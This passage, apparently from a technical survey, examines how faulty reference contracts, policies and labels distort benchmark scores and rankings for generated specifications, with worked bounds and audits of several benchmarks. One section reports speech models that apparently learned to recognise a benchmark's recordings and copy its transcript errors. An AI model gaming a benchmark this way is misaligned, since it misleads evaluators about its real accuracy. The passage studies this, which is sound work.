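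Wang and colleagues illustrate the checks with a function called `min_sublist`, which should return a shortest list from a collection of lists. The generated contract requires the result to be as short as the shortest list in the collection, but doesn't require it to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], it would accept the answer [9]. The reference rejects that answer, so the second implication fails. The other three hold, so the generated contract is looser than the reference. Verus had accepted the program and its contract because the program does return a list of the right length.

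Comparing preconditions as well as postconditions is important, because a useless contract can get a perfect score on its postcondition alone. Nair and colleagues constructed a contract whose postcondition accepted every correct output in their tests and rejected every incorrect one, but whose precondition allowed none of the inputs that the program had to handle.

### Opposite meanings of "sound" and "complete"

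Papers on contracts often report results as "soundness" and "completeness", but some papers swap the meanings of the two words. Wang and colleagues call a contract sound if it accepts nothing that the reference rejects, and complete if it accepts everything that the reference accepts. Under these definitions, the `min_sublist` contract is complete but unsound.

*SpecRL* (2026) calls a specification sound if it accepts everything the program can do, and complete if it accepts nothing else. By that convention, the same kind of omission makes a contract sound but incomplete. Lahiri and *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) also use "sound" for accepting correct behaviour and "complete" for rejecting incorrect behaviour. *VeriAct* (Misu, Ma and Lopes, 2026) calls the first property "correctness" and the second "completeness".

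Even papers that use the same term for postconditions may use different terms for preconditions. *VERINA* and *Verus-SpecGym* both call a postcondition "complete" if it accepts correct outputs. But for a precondition that admits valid inputs, *VERINA* uses "sound" and *Verus-SpecGym* uses "complete". A reader comparing two soundness scores therefore needs to know what a contract had to accept or reject in each study. The terms "stricter" and "looser" avoid this ambiguity.

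### How the methods compare on the same contracts

Wang and colleagues applied several methods to the same generated contracts, which shows how much the choice of method matters. They started with 762 programming tasks, each with a reference program and a reference contract. They then produced 13,716 files using various combinations of four generation systems, five models and two prompt styles. Each file contained a program, a generated contract and the material needed for a proof. Verus accepted 7,134 files, and the researchers analysed the 7,081 of these that contained the function they wanted to test.

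They put each accepted file through three further checks:

- A triviality check looked for preconditions that admit no input and postcondition clauses that every output satisfies.
- A set of test cases checked whether the contract accepted correct outputs, rejected wrong ones and excluded invalid inputs.
- A logical comparison tried to prove the four implications.

Only 2,995 files (42.3%) passed all three checks. At least one check flagged 53.5%, and the rest had no flags but at least one unfinished check.

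The test cases alone gave a more favourable result. They flagged 23.6% of the accepted files, while 4,749 files passed every available case. Verus could prove only 3,000 of those contracts (63.2%) equivalent to their references. A study that used only the test cases would have counted the other 1,749 as successes without proof that they matched.

The choice of measure also affects which system looks best. With one of the models, the share of tasks on which Verus accepted the generated files was 20.6 percentage points higher for the system StarVerus than for its rival, VeruSAGE. But the two systems' rates of proved equivalence to the reference differed by no more than half a percentage point.

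### A failed proof is not a proved difference

The other 36.8% of the contracts that passed the tests may still match their references. An implication that Verus proves is true, but one it fails to prove may be either false or true but too hard for the tool. Wang and colleagues therefore record each attempt as proved, rejected (it finished without a proof) or unresolved (it did not finish, for example because time ran out).

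Nair and colleagues found a pair of contracts that describe the same result, but the automatic search found no proof that they were equivalent. The task was to remove duplicates from a list and sort what remained. The reference contract required the result to be a rearrangement of the list without its duplicates, in ascending order. The generated contract required a strictly ascending list without repeats that had the same members as the input.

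An implication can also fail for a reason that has no practical effect. Suppose two contracts admit only inputs x that are zero or greater. One requires the result to equal x and the other requires it to equal the absolute value of x, so they are equivalent on every input they admit. But Wang and colleagues compare postconditions over all inputs, including those that both contracts exclude. For x = −3, the first postcondition allows a result of −3 and the second does not, so the first does not imply the second. The researchers chose this broader comparison because it shows which part of the contract caused a failure, although it also produces some false alarms.

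Of the files that any check flagged, 44.7% had firmer evidence against them, such as a specific input and output that the contract judged differently from the reference, or a proof that part of the contract was trivial. For another 55.0%, the only evidence was rejected implications. The 53.5% of accepted files that were flagged is therefore not a defect rate. The 63.2% of test-passing contracts found to match their references is a minimum for the same reason.

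Test results can mislead in a similar way when the testing software breaks. In the sorting example, the software could not evaluate the generated contract, but it recorded that the contract accepted none of five correct outputs and rejected none of 15 wrong ones. The contract forbids repeated numbers, yet one of the wrong outputs recorded as accepted was [2, 2, 5]. Across Nair and colleagues' tests on *VERINA* tasks, 357 of 469 recorded failures came with software errors of some kind. A study should count such cases as missing results.

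This problem is less serious for access policies written in a suitably limited language, because a solver can usually return a specific request that the two policies decide differently. A researcher who reads that policies or contracts are "non-equivalent" should check whether the report includes such an example.

### Test cases that depend on the reference

In Wang and colleagues' study, the logical comparison flagged 1,666 of the 1,672 files that the test cases flagged. This agreement is not independent evidence that those contracts were wrong, because the researchers had used the reference to label the test cases.

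A model and some simple rules proposed the test cases. Verus then checked which inputs the reference precondition admitted and which outputs the reference postcondition rejected, and the reference program supplied the correct outputs. An error in the reference could therefore affect both the tests and the logical comparison. Suppose the `min_sublist` reference had also failed to require that the result be in the collection. It would have accepted [9], so the test set could not have included [9] as a wrong output. A generated contract with the same omission would have passed the tests and matched the reference in the logical comparison. The researchers' own review did find probable defects in some of the references.

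Test cases from another source can provide more independent evidence. *Verus-SpecGym* takes its cases from the programming contest site Codeforces. They include "hacks", inputs that contestants devise to break each other's programs. The people who wrote these cases were not working from a reference contract, so they are unlikely to have repeated its omissions.

A common way to produce wrong outputs is to alter a correct output slightly, but when a task has several right answers, the altered output may also be right. Suppose a collection contains the lists [3] and [4], and either is a right answer. If the program returns [3], a poorly designed test might count [4] as wrong, and a contract that properly accepted both lists would lose marks. Wang and colleagues avoid this by keeping an altered output only if the reference contract rejects it, which works as long as the reference is right.

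### Changes that the tests cannot find

Wang and colleagues altered contracts to measure what their test cases miss. They began with 395 generated contracts that Verus had proved equivalent to their references and that passed all their tests. They then added or removed a clause, or tightened or loosened a comparison, for example by changing "n is at least 0" to "n is greater than 0". They kept a change only if Verus still accepted the file and confirmed that the new contract differed in the intended direction. This left 943 variants, each with a known difference from the reference.

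| Change to the contract | Variants | Found by the tests | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition admits fewer inputs | 394 | 391 | 99.2% |
| Precondition admits more inputs | 62 | 46 | 74.2% |
| Postcondition accepts more outputs | 415 | 334 | 80.5% |
| Postcondition accepts fewer outputs | 72 | 0 | 0% |
| All changes | 943 | 771 | 81.8% |

Some changes went undetected because the tests lacked the right case. In one task, the researchers deleted the requirement that a number N be greater than zero. Every invalid input in the test set also broke another requirement, that a list have length N, so the changed contract still excluded them all. Tests would catch such changes if each invalid input broke only one requirement and each wrong output broke only one guarantee.

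Adding similar test cases would not have revealed the 72 stricter postconditions. Suppose the reference program for `min_sublist` always returns the first of several equally short lists. The reference contract accepts any of them, but a generated contract requires the first, so it would reject a correct program that returned the last. Every "correct output" in the test set comes from running the reference program, so all of those outputs satisfy the stricter contract. To reveal the difference, a test would need a correct output that the reference program never produces.

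The overall figure of 81.8% depends on the mix of changes. Stricter postconditions made up only 72 of the 943 variants, mainly because Verus rejected most attempts to create them. If all four kinds of change had been equally common, the tests would have found about 63%.

Apparent differences in that direction were common in the contracts that models wrote. Of the 3,765 accepted files that the logical comparison flagged, 54.0% failed the check that the generated postcondition accepts everything the reference accepts. This was the most common failure among the four implication checks, although some of these files will have failed only because Verus could not find a proof. For 42.5% of the flagged files, Verus proved that the generated contract was equivalent to the reference or stricter, and for 15.9% that it was equivalent or looser. A stricter contract may require too much, as in the example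 of the first shortest list, or it may include a requirement that the reference should have had.

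## Calculating how errors in the reference change the score

If the reference is sometimes wrong, these comparisons count some improvements as mistakes and miss some mistakes that both policies make. Simple arithmetic shows how far these errors can move a score.

### True error, disagreement and reference error

Take a fixed list of requests and give each the same weight. Three quantities matter:

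- The disagreement, d, is the share of requests that the generated policy and the reference decide differently.
- The reference error, r, is the share that the reference decides differently from the intended policy.
- The true error, e, is the share that the generated policy decides differently from the intended policy.

A study measures d, but people want to know e. The two are related through b, the share of requests on which the reference is wrong and the generated policy differs from it. A request has only two possible decisions, so the generated policy must be right on all of these requests.

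The generated policy can go wrong by differing from a reference that is right, which happens on a share d − b of the requests. It can also go wrong by agreeing with a reference that is wrong, which happens on a share r − b. Adding the two gives the true error:

e = d + r − 2b

Nobody can observe b without knowing the intended policy, but it can't be negative, and it can't be larger than d or r because it is part of both. If b is zero, the true error is d + r. If b is as large as possible, the true error is the difference between d and r. Therefore:

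|d − r| ≤ e ≤ d + r

*Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) derives upper and lower bounds for the same problem, in which the person labeling a classifier's test data can make mistakes.

A policy that always agrees with the reference (d = 0) makes the same errors as the reference, so its true error is r. A policy with no errors (e = 0) still disagrees with the reference whenever the reference is wrong, so d = r.

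### The clinic's score

The clinic's reference wrongly permits 18 requests and wrongly denies five. The generated policy wrongly permits nine and wrongly denies five. To work out how often they disagree, we need to know how many of these mistakes they share.

Suppose the two policies' errors are independent within each group of requests. Among the 100 requests the clinic wants to permit, the generated policy is then equally likely to be wrong whether or not the reference is wrong, and the same holds among the 900 the clinic wants to deny. The generated policy decides 95% of the first group correctly, so we expect it to be right on 4.75 of the five requests the reference wrongly denies. It decides 99% of the second group correctly, so we expect it to be right on 17.82 of the 18 the reference wrongly permits. We calculate the other expected counts in the same way.

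| Requests | Only the generated policy wrong | Only the reference wrong | Both wrong | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 intended permits | 4.75 | 4.75 | 0.25 | 90.25 |
| 900 intended denials | 8.82 | 17.82 | 0.18 | 873.18 |
| All 1,000 | 13.57 | 22.57 | 0.43 | 963.43 |

The policies disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the expected disagreement is about 36 requests, or 3.6%. The model got 14 decisions wrong, but a study would report 96.4% agreement, and a reader would probably conclude that the model got 36 wrong. The administrator made the mistake in more than 60% of the disagreements.

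The identity gives the correct true error: 3.614% + 2.3% − 2 × 2.257% = 1.4%. Without the overlap, the disagreement and the reference error show only that the true error lies between about 1.3% and 5.9%. The actual value is near the lower bound because independent errors rarely coincide when both are rare.

An exact copy of the reference would score 100%, even though it has more errors than the generated policy.

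### Wrong permissions in the reference do the most damage

Researchers often score the two kinds of request separately. Sensitivity is the share of intended permits that a policy permits, and specificity is the share of intended denials that it denies. The generated policy's true sensitivity is 95% and its true specificity is 99%. Scoring it against the reference instead of the intended policy gives its "apparent" sensitivity and specificity.

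People who evaluate medical tests have the same problem, because they often have to compare a new test with an older one that also makes mistakes. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, give a formula for apparent sensitivity when errors are independent. In the terms used here, let p be the share of requests that should be permitted, and write Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, with G for the generated policy and R for the reference:

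apparent Se = [p × Se(G) × Se(R) + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp(G)) × (1 − Sp(R))] ÷ share of requests the reference permits

The numerator is the share of requests that both policies permit, including those they permit rightly and those they permit wrongly. In the clinic, these come to 90.25 + 0.18 = 90.43 requests out of 1,000. The reference permits 113, so the apparent sensitivity is 90.43/113, or 80.0%, compared with a true sensitivity of 95%. The model appears to deny one legitimate request in five when it actually denies one in twenty.

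Subtil and colleagues also derive the size of the shortfall, which simplifies to:

true Se − apparent Se = (share of the reference's permits that are wrong) × (Se(G) + Sp(G) − 1)

Of the reference's 113 permits, 18 (15.9%) are wrong. Multiplying that share by 0.94 gives a shortfall of 15 percentage points. The formula doesn't include the reference's wrong denials. They shrink the set of requests used to measure sensitivity, but if errors are independent, the remaining requests are still a fair sample of the intended permits. Wrong denials lower apparent specificity only from 99% to 98.5%, because only five of the 887 denials are wrong.

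Wrong permissions matter most when few requests should be permitted. In the next table, the reference always has 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and the generated policy always has 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Only the number of requests that should be permitted changes.

| Intended permits per 1,000 requests | Share of the reference's permits that are wrong | Apparent sensitivity (true value 95%) |
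|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.1% | 93.1% |
| 100 | 15.9% | 80.0% |
| 50 | 28.6% | 68.1% |
| 10 | 67.6% | 31.5% |

In the last row, the reference rightly permits about ten requests and wrongly permits about 20, so a model that denies the wrongly permitted ones seems to miss most of what it should allow. Access policies often resemble this case because most staff don't need most records, and policies taken from live systems also tend to be too loose. A low sensitivity score against such a reference is therefore weak evidence that a model is too strict.

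### Shared mistakes raise the score

Policies written from the same guidelines tend to share omissions, so their errors are not independent. Suppose the generated policy and the reference both lack the rule for covering staff and wrongly deny the same five of the 100 requests that should be permitted. If the reference has no other errors, the generated policy's sensitivity appears to be 100% when it is actually 95%.

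Subtil and colleagues add a term to the formula for apparent sensitivity to account for this. The term depends on how far the two tests' results vary together among people who have the disease, and separately among people who don't. It is positive if the tests tend to make the same mistakes and negative if they tend to make different ones. Imperfect references therefore don't always make a new method look worse than it is.

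In the clinic example, the agreement score depends on how many errors the generated policy shares with the reference. If all 14 of the generated policy's errors fall on requests that the reference also gets wrong, the two disagree on only nine requests and the score is 99.1%. If none do, the two disagree on 37 requests and the score is 96.3%. The generated policy has the same number of errors, sensitivity and specificity in both cases.

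It helps to rewrite the identity in terms of copying. Let c be the share of the reference's errors that the generated policy repeats. Then b = r × (1 − c), and:

e = d − r × (1 − 2c)

If the generated policy repeats exactly half of the reference's errors, the two effects cancel and the disagreement equals the true error. The agreement score makes the policy look worse than it is if it repeats fewer than half, and better than it is if it repeats more.

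### Bounds without assuming independence

Since c is usually unknown, a researcher can either assume a value for it or report every result consistent with the data. The second approach is called partial identification. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2023) derives the narrowest possible bounds on a medical test's sensitivity and specificity when the reference's own sensitivity and specificity are known but the overlap in errors is not.

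In the clinic example, both policies permit about 90.4 requests, the reference alone permits another 22.6, and the generated policy alone permits another 13.6. Suppose the reference has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%. Since it permits 113 requests, we can calculate that 100 requests should be permitted overall, so the reference wrongly permits 18 and wrongly denies five.

In the worst case for the generated policy, the 90.4 requests that both policies permit include all 18 wrong permits, and the generated policy also denies all five requests that the reference wrongly denies. It therefore correctly permits 72.4 of the 100. In the best case, it permits none of the 18 and all of the five, so it correctly permits 95.4.

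The generated policy permits 104 requests, so each additional correct permit means one fewer incorrect permit. Sensitivity and specificity therefore rise together, from 72.4% and 96.5% in the worst case to 95.4% and 99.0% in the best. Total errors fall from about 59 to about 13, which matches the bounds of 5.9% and 1.3%.

In the best case, the generated policy beats the reference on both measures. A conventional study excludes this possibility because it assumes that the reference is perfect. Obradović points out that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in its guidance that such a study can never show that a new test is better than its reference. The bounds don't prove that the clinic's generated policy is better, since in the worst case it is worse on both measures. But they leave the question open, so a researcher can look for evidence to settle it.

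Additional assumptions narrow the bounds. In one of Obradović's examples, the reference is right 90% of the time on both sick and healthy people, and the two tests disagree on 10% of people. The new test's sensitivity and specificity could be anywhere from 80% to 100%. But if the new test is at least as likely to repeat an error as to avoid it wherever the reference is wrong, the upper limit drops to 90%, so the new test can't be more accurate than the reference. As before, if c is at least one half, the true error can't be smaller than the disagreement.

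That assumption is reasonable for some medical tests. When a laboratory test for COVID-19 misses an infection, it is usually because the swab picked up no virus, and a rapid test using a swab from the same place will probably miss the infection too. In the study that supported emergency authorisation of a widely used rapid test, the test missed 15.4% of the infections that the laboratory test found. Obradović assumes that the laboratory test finds 90% of infections and never gives a false positive, and calculates that the rapid test actually missed between 20% and 23.9% of all infections. Similarly, if a rule is missing from the guidelines for an access policy, the reference policy will omit it and the policy being tested probably will too.

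These calculations require some knowledge of how often the reference is wrong. Measuring that seems to require a better reference, whose own errors would then need measuring. Obradović instead accepts a range of values for the reference's error rate. If the clinic knew only that this rate was between 1% and 4%, a disagreement of 3.6% would be consistent with any true error from zero to 7.6%. That range is too wide to be much use, so it is worth paying people to check a sample of the reference's decisions.

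### All-or-nothing scoring

Many studies score a generated policy one if it is equivalent to the reference and zero if it isn't, rather than counting the requests on which the two agree. They then report the share of tasks that scored one. A single wrong decision in the reference is therefore enough to give a correct policy a zero. For example, a perfect policy for the clinic would score zero even though it would agree with the administrator's policy on 97.7% of requests.

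Suppose a share q of a benchmark's references is wrong. A generator that always writes the intended policy will fail every task with a wrong reference, so it can score at most 1 − q. It will score less if the checker fails to prove some true equivalences. A generator can score above 1 − q only by reproducing the references' mistakes.

The value of q can be much larger than the share of wrong rules. If each reference contains ten rules, and each rule has an independent 3% chance of being wrong, about 26% of the references will contain at least one wrong rule. The ceiling is then about 74%.

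The audit of CLEVER, a benchmark for writing and proving programs, found about half of the 161 references faulty, which gives an idea of how low the ceiling can be. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, in its first run, wrote 147 specifications that the audit classed as valid readings of the task, but only 59 of its specifications matched their references. All but one of those matches were on tasks with sound references. The benchmark's score of 36.6% is therefore a poor measure of how often the model wrote a defensible specification. The audit's figure of 91.3% is probably a better guide, although the model itself judged validity, with the researchers inspecting its work.

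The bounds given for requests at the start of this section also apply to whole policies. AutoCedar matched the gold policy in 89.0% of cases. If 5% of the gold policies were wrong (a figure chosen only for illustration), the share of AutoCedar's policies that were correct could be anywhere from 84% to 94%.

Graded scores also have ceilings. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) calculates the highest agreement that an ideal essay-marking program could reach, given the noise in the human marks. On two benchmarks, current programs often agreed with human marks more closely than human markers agreed with one another, yet remained below the ceiling, so agreement between two people is a poor estimate of the best possible score. If the markers share a bias, the real ceiling may be lower than the calculated one, because the calculation treats that bias as part of the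 right answer.

### When the worse generator ranks first

A benchmark can understate everyone's accuracy and still rank generators correctly. Whether it does depends on how often each one repeats the reference's errors.

With request-by-request scoring, a policy's rate of disagreement with the reference equals its own error rate plus the reference's error rate, minus twice the share of requests on which both are wrong. The reference's error rate is the same for every policy, so a policy that makes more errors than another still gets the better score if the difference in errors shared with the reference is more than half the difference in total errors.

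Suppose a second model writes a policy for the clinic with 20 errors, 10 of which are also in the reference. This policy differs from the reference on 20 + 23 − 2 × 10 = 23 requests, so it scores 97.7%. The first model's policy has fewer errors, 14, but scores lower, at 96.4%.

All-or-nothing scoring can reverse a ranking in the same way. Imagine a benchmark in which 20% of the references are wrong.

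| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on tasks with a sound reference | 90% | 85% |
| Correct on tasks with a wrong reference | 90% | 40% |
| Reproduces the wrong reference | 0% | 50% |
| True success rate | 90% | 76% |
| Benchmark score | 72% | 78% |

B matches 85% of the sound references and 50% of the faulty ones, so it scores 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 50% = 78%. In general, if a fraction q of the references are faulty, B outranks A when q times B's lead in reproducing faulty references is greater than (1 − q) times A's lead on sound ones. When two generators are nearly equal on sound references, a small difference in how often they reproduce faulty ones can determine which ranks higher.

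*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves that a classifier that is always correct still gets the highest expected accuracy when a label's chance of being wrong depends only on the true answer. In a permit-or-deny setting, the labels must also be right more often than wrong for both kinds of request. A copy of the reference can score higher without contradicting this result, because it reproduces the reference's particular mistakes, which a classifier can't predict if they are random in this way.

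Mistakes in policies are rarely like that, because a forgotten rule affects the same people every time. A model can make the same mistake if it reads the same guidelines or learns from other policies that leave out the rule.

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) measured how correcting a benchmark changes the ranking of systems that translate English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. It examined 100 questions from BIRD, a widely used benchmark, found faults in 48, corrected them, and reran 16 systems. The top-ranked system fell to seventh, and the second-ranked system fell to eleventh. Another system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh to joint first. The correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.32, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

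For example, several reference queries counted rows without removing duplicates, so CHESS lost marks for removing them. Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, left the duplicates in on two of the same questions and got credit, which it lost when the reference queries were corrected.

Wrong references explain only part of the change in rankings. The researchers also rewrote 19 of the questions, which made part of the test clearer. Correcting only the SQL produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking on the fully corrected questions. With just 100 questions, a few answers can also move a system several places.

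*SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large a lead must be to be reliable. Correcting one reference can change the gap between two systems by at most two questions, because one system can gain a question while the other loses one. BIRD's development set has 1,534 questions, and the paper estimates that about 37% have faulty references. If every correction changed the gap by the full two questions, in a random direction, the gap would typically shift by about 3.1 percentage points. The paper concludes that leads under 5.09 points are not reliable, and that the top system can't be reliably distinguished from the next 20.

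Zhou and colleagues call this estimate conservative because similar systems tend to gain or lose on the same corrections. That holds for random shifts, but the change can be larger than the estimate if one system repeats the references' errors and another avoids them, because the corrections then all move the gap in the same direction. In the smaller study, the gap between CHESS and SFT CodeS-15B grew from 6 points to 29.

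Rankings can be more stable when the systems differ widely in ability. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) corrected labels in an image-recognition benchmark and compared the rankings of 103 models before and after. The agreement between the two rankings was 0.90, where 1 means identical, so about one pair of models in 20 switched order.

The same study shows that a score can barely change even when many individual verdicts do, because most of the changes cancel out. The best model's score rose from 64.3% to 65.3% on the corrected images. It gained credit for 26% of its original errors and lost credit for 13% of its original successes, so the verdict changed on about 18% of the images.

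Even a fairly accurate reference can misrank systems whose scores are close. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) observes that, in tests of which meaning a word has in context, a few percent of wrong labels can decide the order of the leading systems when they are within a point of one another. The earlier *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten popular data sets, and warned about the effect on choosing between models.

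### Measuring how often a model repeats the reference's errors

All these calculations depend on an unknown quantity, c, the share of the reference's errors that a generator repeats. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, measured something very close to c for speech recognition. They tested 11 open models on VoxPopuli, a benchmark of European Parliament recordings whose reference transcripts are often wrong. For example, a transcript might begin "Mr President" when the speaker says "Thank you, Mr President".

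The researchers used a panel of four accurate transcription models to find such errors, and marked a passage as a reference error when all four disagreed with the transcript in the same way. When they tested a panel member, they relied on the other three. The panel flagged 1,113 errors, affecting about 3% of the words. Human annotators had also checked a subset, where they marked 93% of the errors that the panel flagged.

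The researchers then counted how often each model wrote the transcript's mistake instead of what the speaker had said. The six models with the best benchmark scores got 5.4% to 5.8% of words wrong and repeated 18% to 30% of the reference errors. Every model that got at least 6.5% of words wrong repeated 10% or fewer of the reference errors. On errors identified by human annotators, the rates were higher, at 38% to 52% for the top six and 7% to 19% for the others.

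Copying on this scale could explain much of the top group's lead. If the reference is wrong on 3% of words, a model that repeats an additional 20% of those errors gains about 0.6 percentage points. The gap between the weakest of the top six and the best of the rest is 0.7 points. The 0.6-point gain is a rough estimate, because a model can also write something that matches neither the speaker nor the reference.

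Mishearing alone doesn't explain the six models' errors. In a set of clips that opened with "Thank you, Mr President", five of the models never transcribed that phrase when given the whole clip, and the sixth did so 6% of the time. When the researchers cut the recording down to those opening words, the same models transcribed them in 67% to 100% of cases. Adding eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of a benchmark clip also greatly reduced the copying for most of the six. The models had apparently learned to recognise the benchmark's recordings and follow the habits of its transcripts. The researchers don't know how this happened in training.

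Lebryk and colleagues note that any model scoring below 3% on this benchmark must be repeating some of its errors. Similarly, a score above the 1 − q ceiling on a policy benchmark would suggest that the model is repeating errors in the reference policy.

The same measurement would be simple for access policies if a researcher had a list of requests that the reference is known to decide wrongly. The researcher could run those requests through the generated policy and count how many of the wrong decisions it repeats. For the clinic's second model, the count would be ten out of 23. Its disagreement and the reference error are both 2.3%, so its true error is 2.3% − 2.3% × (1 − 20/23) = 2.0%, or 20 requests, which is correct. Getting the list is difficult, because someone has to check the reference against what the clinic wants.

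## Checking the reference before scoring anything against it

Someone who knows what the clinic wants could find all 23 of the administrator's errors by going through the 1,000 decisions one at a time. That is slow and expensive, and cheaper checks can remove many faults first. Some of them need only a computer and the reference. Others need the text it came from, a list of cases with known answers, or a second author. None needs a generated policy, so researchers can run them before they test any model. In rough order of cost, they are:

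| Check | Faults it can find | Faults it can't find |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing and validation | Misspelt names, type errors | A valid name in the wrong place |
| Vacuity | A policy that permits everything or nothing | A rule that is somewhat too loose or too strict |
| Consistency | Rules that can't all hold, or that never take effect | Rules that fit together but are wrong |
| Comparison with the task text | A reference that contradicts its own task | A fault in the text |
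| Known good and bad cases | A wrong decision on a listed case | A wrong decision on any other case |
| Mutation | Parts of the reference that no listed case tests | A rule that nobody wrote |
| A second author | Slips and differing readings | A mistake that both authors make |

### Parsing and validation

The first step is to run the reference through its language's own validator. About half of the Cedar statements and Rego policies that Mostofa and colleagues collected would fail this check. *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies* (Martin and Xie, 2007) gives an example that shows the limits of validation. A policy for a digital archive has rules for an item called `demo:5`. If the policy's author types `demo5` by mistake, the rules no longer cover the item, but a validator with a list of the archive's items will reject the name. If the author types `demo:6` by mistake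 and the archive has an item with that name, the policy passes.

### Vacuity

A valid policy may still decide every request the same way. A solver can check for this by searching for one request that the policy permits and one that it denies. A small slip can cause this problem. Martin and Xie's archive policy has rules that stop three named users from retrieving the item, followed by a last rule that permits everyone. The first applicable rule decides each request, so the three users are denied. If the policy instead used the setting under which any permit rule wins, the last rule would let them in too.

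For contracts, the equivalent fault is a precondition that no input satisfies or a postcondition that every output satisfies. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces several ways to test specifications for such faults and gives an example of the harm they can do. In 2022, the company Notional Finance found a double-spending flaw in a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) that was already in use and had a formal proof. Part of the contract's specification was vacuous, so the proof had not ruled the flaw out.

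Their least resource-intensive tool reads the text of a contract and looks for inputs and outputs that the contract fails to constrain. Suppose a contract for a sorting program requires only that the result be in ascending order. The tool raises its strongest warning because no postcondition mentions the input. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy this contract. In six published systems with formal proofs, the researchers found five faults by following up the tool's warnings. Only one of the five triggered the strongest warning. The other four triggered a weaker one, that the contract constrains only part of the output, and each of these took less than an hour to confirm. Two of the four were in an AWS encryption library, where the contract would have accepted a program that output a single zero byte for every message.

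A specification can also pass a model checker because the checker was given no property to test. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) collects 403 gold specifications in TLA+, a language for describing how concurrent and distributed systems behave. Each has a configuration file for a model checker, which explores every state the system can reach and tests whatever properties the file lists. All 403 specifications pass, but only 291 of the files list an explicit property, such as a condition that must always hold, so a pass for the other 112 confirms only that the specification runs.

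The researchers also flagged 46 of the 146 gold specifications of systems because each has only one reachable state, so it passes because nothing ever changes. On the remaining 100, three leading models produced 30 specifications that passed, but nine of those never left their initial state and another nine were checked only for having the right types of data. People who write references can make the same mistakes, so it helps to check what a reference was tested for as well as whether it passed.

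### Consistency

Contradictions in a Cedar access policy are easy to miss because the language resolves them without reporting an error. Suppose the musician from the album example adds a rule that permits the producer to download one embargoed track. The existing ban on embargoed tracks overrides it, so the new rule never takes effect. A solver can find the problem by searching for a request that matches the permit rule but no forbid rule. If there is none, the permit rule has no effect, and somebody has to decide which of the two rules is wrong. Martin and Xie note that switching a rule from permit to deny should always change the decision on some request, and that no change is a strong sign of an error.

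Program specifications have no such tie-break, so no program can satisfy contradictory ones. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 43 software projects with 2,705 specifications, which AI agents must prove in Lean. If an agent can't prove a specification, the agent may have failed or the specification may be wrong. Agents can therefore submit a proof that the benchmark is at fault. The proof can take three forms, in which C is the reference program, P is any program, S is a specification and ∃ means "there exists".

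| What the agent proves | Formula |
|---|---|
| The reference program breaks at least one specification | ¬(S₁(C) ∧ … ∧ Sₙ(C)) |
| No program can satisfy a particular specification | ¬∃P: S(P) |
| Some program satisfies each specification in a group, but no program satisfies them all | ∃P: Sᵢ(P) for each i, and ¬∃P: S₁(P) ∧ … ∧ Sₖ(P) |

Agents found faults of all three kinds:

- In a library for lists of bits, three specifications said that combining two lists preserves the length of the first. The reference program cuts the result to the shorter list, so they are false when the second list is shorter.
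- In a key-value store, three specifications had to hold for any way of comparing keys, including one that gives the same answer for every pair. No program could satisfy them.
- In a project that decodes Base64, a common way of writing data as text, one specification required the program to accept "=" as padding. Another required it to reject every character between "9" and "A" in the standard ordering, which includes "=". This conflict had survived type-checking and manual review.

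The audit found 38 faulty specifications in nine of the 43 projects, along with six groups of specifications that no program could satisfy together. Eighteen of the 38 had mistranslated definitions, although 16 of those were in a single project. Another 17 were missing conditions.

A computer checks each proof, so there is little doubt that something is wrong, but people still have to decide what to change. Ye and colleagues judged every case by hand against the original source code. They got one repair in the bit-list library wrong at first, and a second agent's audit exposed the mistake. They then proved that the reference program satisfies all seven specifications they repaired in that library, because an agent's failure to refute a specification doesn't show that it is true.

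The researchers acknowledge that the audit can't establish whether a specification is complete or has the right meaning. If they had mistranslated a rule the same way in both the specification and the reference program, the two would have matched and the audit would have missed the error.

### Comparison with the task text

A reference can be valid and consistent but belong to a different task from the one the model receives. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) audited a benchmark in which agents use simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. For each task, the benchmark stores the tool calls that a correct agent should make. In 360 of the 945 tasks that Gurram could verify (38%), the stored calls contradicted the request the agent saw.

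The faults came from the programs that generated the tasks. Some picked one random value for the request and another for the stored answer, so a user might ask for a five-day forecast when the stored call specifies three days. Others ignored conditions such as "if it is in stock", or stored the same placeholder call every time. The most common contradictions involved the product (96 tasks), the number of forecast days (91), the set of tools (58) and the appointment date (57).

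Gurram rebuilt the reference from the requests. Agents got 46.8% of the baseline tasks right when scored against the rebuilt reference, but would have got 27.5% against the stored one. The ranking of the models changed little.

This check took little effort because the requests followed 38 templates that a program could read. For ordinary prose, people have to make the comparison. Bisharat and colleagues had two annotators compare each of 400 English descriptions with the specification it described. In the set used to test models, the annotators judged 83% fully faithful, 14% partly faithful and 3% unfaithful. Comparing by hand can also reveal clauses that careful readers interpret differently, which the owner then needs to resolve.

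A comparison with the text can't reveal a rule that the text itself leaves out.

### Known good and bad cases

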